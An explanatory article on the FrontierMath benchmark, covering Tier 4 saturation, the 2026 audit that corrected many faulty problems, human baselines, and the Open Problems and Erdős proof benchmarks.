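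Even so, Astra may well be better at mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. As of mid-November, Epoch AI listed no changes to Tier 4 since the June corrections.

### What forecasters expected

The mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the research-level problems in 2024 and called them extremely challenging. He thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest, in what was then the top tier, for several years. Less than two years after the benchmark's launch, models had saturated Tier 4, which Epoch AI had designed to be even harder.

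Epoch AI's remark about Tier 4, though hedged, was further off. It wrote that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". That can no longer be tested on the seven problems that Epoch AI removed in June 2026, but models solved the last of the other 43 after 14 months.

Forecasters who could see the rapid progress of early 2026 also predicted scores that were too low. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, people trade on the best score by the end of 2026. In February, traders put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%. In May they still put it at 4%, and they considered a score between 60% and 70% most likely.

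The traders have a partial excuse, because Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, and even a perfect solver might not have reached 90% on a test with that many faults. The market's rules said that an updated version of comparable difficulty would count, but few traders can have expected so many changes.

Epoch AI made a more quantitative forecast for the base set in October 2025. It started from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On some other benchmarks, pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. If FrontierMath followed the same pattern, models of the time could have solved every problem given enough attempts.

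Epoch AI tested this by running GPT-5 on the base set 32 times. Pass@k rose from 29% for one attempt to 46% for 32, but the gains shrank steadily, from 5.4 points between one attempt and two to 1.5 points between 16 and 32. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%.

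Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models from several companies solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. The models mostly solved the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI roughly estimated that unlimited further runs of all these models would have solved less than 70% of the problems.

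That ceiling applied only to the models of the time. For new models, Epoch AI projected from the trend in scores that a single run would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March, well short of that projection and below the 57% that earlier models had reached between them. Its whole gain on the base set could therefore have come from solving the same problems more reliably. On Tier 4, however, it solved 18 problems, about twice as many as all models together had solved by October, so some of its gain there must have come from problems that no model had solved by then.

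The 70% projection may have been a better estimate of the models' ability than the scores suggest. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in about 10% of the problems, but the June corrections affected 42%.

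## What a FrontierMath score shows

### The 2026 audit

According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath contained more errors than expected, and Epoch AI then began an audit. Epoch AI used the language models GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

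A month later, Epoch AI released the results as v2. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so the audit changed 42% of them.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The error can be in a problem's statement, in the stored answer or in the program that checks a submission. One of the first public sample problems, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, contained a formula that made no sense. The problem had been online for four months when a reader reported the error in early 2025. The problem's author fixed the formula but added that models seemed to have understood the intended meaning. A model can therefore sometimes get the point despite a faulty statement, but it will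 nearly always lose the point if the stored answer is wrong. The 42% figure probably overestimates the share of v1 problems that no model could have got right, both for this reason and because the models had flagged only a third of the problems as fatally wrong.

Even an error rate of one third is far above the earlier estimates. Epoch AI estimated the rate at 7% when it launched the benchmark. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and assumed 10% to be safe. The problems were hard for human reviewers to check because a specialist may need days to solve one from scratch, and secrecy kept out most other readers who might have spotted a mistake.

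The corrections changed scores substantially. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems (35%) in v1 and 30 of 41 (73%) in v2. The removal of seven problems explains little of this increase. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, removing them would have raised its score only to 17 of 41 (41%).

GPT-5.5 therefore solved at least 13 more problems than before, and most of these were probably among the 12 that Epoch AI had corrected. At its overall v2 success rate, the model would have solved about nine of the 12, so the other few must come from luck or from a difference in how the model was run.

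GPT-5.5 may also have had a slight advantage on v2 because it helped choose which problems people re-examined. A model is more likely to flag a wrong stored answer if its own answer is different. Mathematicians reviewed the flags, so the effect is probably small. Few errors can remain in Tier 4, because models have now solved every problem in it at least once, and a model would rarely arrive at a wrong stored answer unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author.

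The order of the models changed little, as expected, since all of them had faced the same faulty problems. Most comparisons between models on v1 therefore still hold, except close ones, which were never reliable. The steep rise in v1 scores was also real, since the same errors were present throughout. Comparisons between scores on the held-out problems and scores on those OpenAI had are less secure, because errors may have been more common in one group.

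A v1 score is a poor guide to how much of the mathematics a model could do. By May 2026, AI systems had collectively solved 25 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI later corrected or removed as many as 19 of the 48. If models could not get credit for any of those 19, they had solved 25 of the 29 sound problems.

### How much of the 2025 ceiling came from errors

In October 2025 Epoch AI had taken a similar shortfall in the base set as a limit of the models. Its estimate that less than 70% of the problems were within reach relied on pass@k. If a model has a probability q of solving a certain problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

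1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

This approaches 1 as k grows, provided that q is above zero, but k may have to be very large. Epoch AI gave the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model then succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. GPT-5 failed in all 132 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, but the model in the example would also fail in all 132 attempts 88% of the time.

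Epoch AI estimated its ceiling of 70% by starting with the 57% of problems that at least one model had solved. It then added one percentage point for GPT-5 and six for ChatGPT Agent by extrapolating the shrinking gains from repeated runs, and guessed another six for all the other models combined. It set aside 10% of the problems as possibly faulty and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach.

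On a pass@k curve, a problem with a wrong stored answer looks the same as one that is far too hard, because q is practically zero in both cases. The 10% allowance for such errors now looks much too small. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, the same subtraction would leave no problems out of reach. Epoch AI drew the ten problems for its 132-attempt test from those that no model had solved, where faulty problems would have been most common, so GPT-5 may have had no chance of solving several of them.

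Models had failed to solve 125 of the 290 private problems. At least some of these were probably sound, although the audit later changed 128 problems in the base set, enough to include all 125. Models solved fewer problems in the higher tiers, as expected if difficulty limited them, though harder problems may also contain more errors. At least some of GPT-5's failures reflect real limits, because it left 156 problems unsolved after 32 runs, and at least 28 of those were problems that the audit left unchanged.

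### The competition at MIT

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to find out how well people do on FrontierMath. About 40 people took part. Some were undergraduates with very strong contest records, and others had a doctorate or were working towards one. They formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. Seven of the problems were general enough for a good undergraduate to attempt. The other 16 were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts taking part.

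The average team solved 19% of the problems, and o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. Individual teams' scores ranged from 13% to 26%. Between them, the teams solved eight problems (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

The average team score is too low to compare fairly with the model's, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields. The combined human score is too high, because it counts eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had only one. Epoch AI settled on a human baseline of 20–30% for the competition problems.

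This result is harder to apply to the full benchmark. Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the base set. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the base set's mix of tiers, which raised the human scores to about 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. The same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, but it scored only 19% on the full set. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor, people would have scored about 15% to 27%, below the 30–50% that Epoch AI proposed as a baseline.

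The time limit put the human teams at a disadvantage. Epoch AI rates Tier 3 problems as several days' work, but participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem and might not have gained much from more time. The competition also took place before the audit. If errors were as common in these 23 problems as in the rest of the base set, about ten of them were faulty, which would have lowered the scores of both the teams and the model.

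The competition suggests that o4-mini was about as good as a strong, mixed team working under time pressure. Epoch AI expected models to clearly pass its 30–50% baseline by the end of 2025. The best score that December was about 40%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% the following March.

### Right answers without proofs

The human teams, like the models, only had to give answers. Mathematicians mostly care about proofs, and a model that gets the right answer may not be able to prove it. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a proof-based contest for school students, made this objection on LessWrong in early 2025. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath, but the medallist knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve.

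The writer also tried o3-mini on a Hungarian school competition and judged it somewhat worse than they had been in ninth grade. In one problem, a grasshopper jumps around the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. The question is whether its jump lengths can also include every positive integer exactly once. The model failed every time and consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong.

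In the writer's experience, contests with numerical answers mainly reward recognising a familiar idea and calculating accurately. The writer suspected that many FrontierMath problems likewise needed few new ideas. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems, almost as high a share as in the whole set, so the tiers did not seem to measure how hard the problems were for the model.

Part of the mismatch arose because the writer had used the ordinary chat interface, while OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer. Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who had read the transcripts of OpenAI's high-scoring run, replied that the model was fairly good at catching its own mistakes and trying another route. But Glazer had himself expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the IMO because it scored 25% on FrontierMath. He knew the problems best and still misjudged what a score meant for proofs,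 so outsiders were even more likely to misjudge it.

Models have also reached Tier 4 answers without a full argument, as in the first three solutions. The numerical shortcuts that earlier models tried on Jay Pantone's problem, the last to be solved, all failed, so the rule against guessable answers worked in this case. GPT-6 Astra's solution resembled Pantone's own, which is good evidence of how Astra solved that problem but little evidence of how it solved the others, because the grader doesn't check the reasoning.

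Tests that grade proofs show more directly whether models can write research-level proofs. *First Proof* used ten questions from its contributors' own research, which they had already answered in unpublished proofs of about five pages or less. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. Models can now write research-level proofs, although a FrontierMath score could not have established this.

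Many mathematicians evidently find the models useful too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Open Problems

Epoch AI responded by testing models on problems nobody had solved. It released FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems and expanded it to 50 in July. Unsolved problems have no stored answers, so Epoch AI chose ones whose solution is an object that a program can check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but mathematicians had tried for years to find one.

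Mathematicians rate each problem on a four-step scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI retires a problem once anyone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. Models therefore receive no percentage score. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, probably between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the checking programs could confirm, so a model's failure on any one problem means little.

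GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution, which settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 (Epoch AI, *First AI solution on FrontierMath*). Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to write up the result for publication. In July, however, Epoch AI removed the problem after deciding it had not been notable enough to include.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that Epoch AI had announced a second solution. This was probably David Turturean's proof about the 2-adic absolute Galois group, an object in number theory. Turturean obtained the proof in late July, mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. Epoch AI had rated the problem a "solid result", one step above Brian's.

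In August a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Epoch AI provisionally counted this as solved by AI. The same month it counted the M₂₃ problem, a "major advance" on its scale, as solved by humans, although the solvers had used AI. One solver said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and reclassified several earlier solutions.

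Automatic checking caused trouble again in July, when Epoch AI removed two problems because the programs that check them would not have identified correct solutions reliably enough. One of the problems, which Epoch AI had used in January as its example of a "breakthrough", was to find an algorithm for deciding whether a knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself once.

### FrontierMath Erdős

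Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, and the programs that check answers to Open Problems can't check such proofs. In September 2026 Epoch AI added a benchmark that requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a conjecture whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

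A model can succeed by proving a conjecture or by disproving it. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and works without internet access. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. In the same month, OpenAI published Astra's score of almost 98% on Tier 4.

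Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, spending over $220,000 on these and the benchmark run together. The extra attempts brought the number of conjectures Astra had solved to five. One of the newly solved conjectures was the oldest on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be smaller than any such fraction if n is large enough.

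Epoch AI made 172 further attempts at 56 of the conjectures that Astra had not solved, and every attempt failed.

The requirement to use Lean probably makes the scores too low, because a model may find a proof but use up its budget while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The written proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version, which had to prove a deep theorem from scratch, had 1.2 million lines.

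The benchmark also does not test the ability to choose questions, which is often the harder part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, so the total is not a score for any one model. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI on 6 October, which did not follow Epoch AI's rules or budget. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew three of the results within days.

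These solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models. Epoch AI can then exclude every conjecture that someone solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Based on the solutions known at the end of October, 51 of the 68 conjectures would remain.
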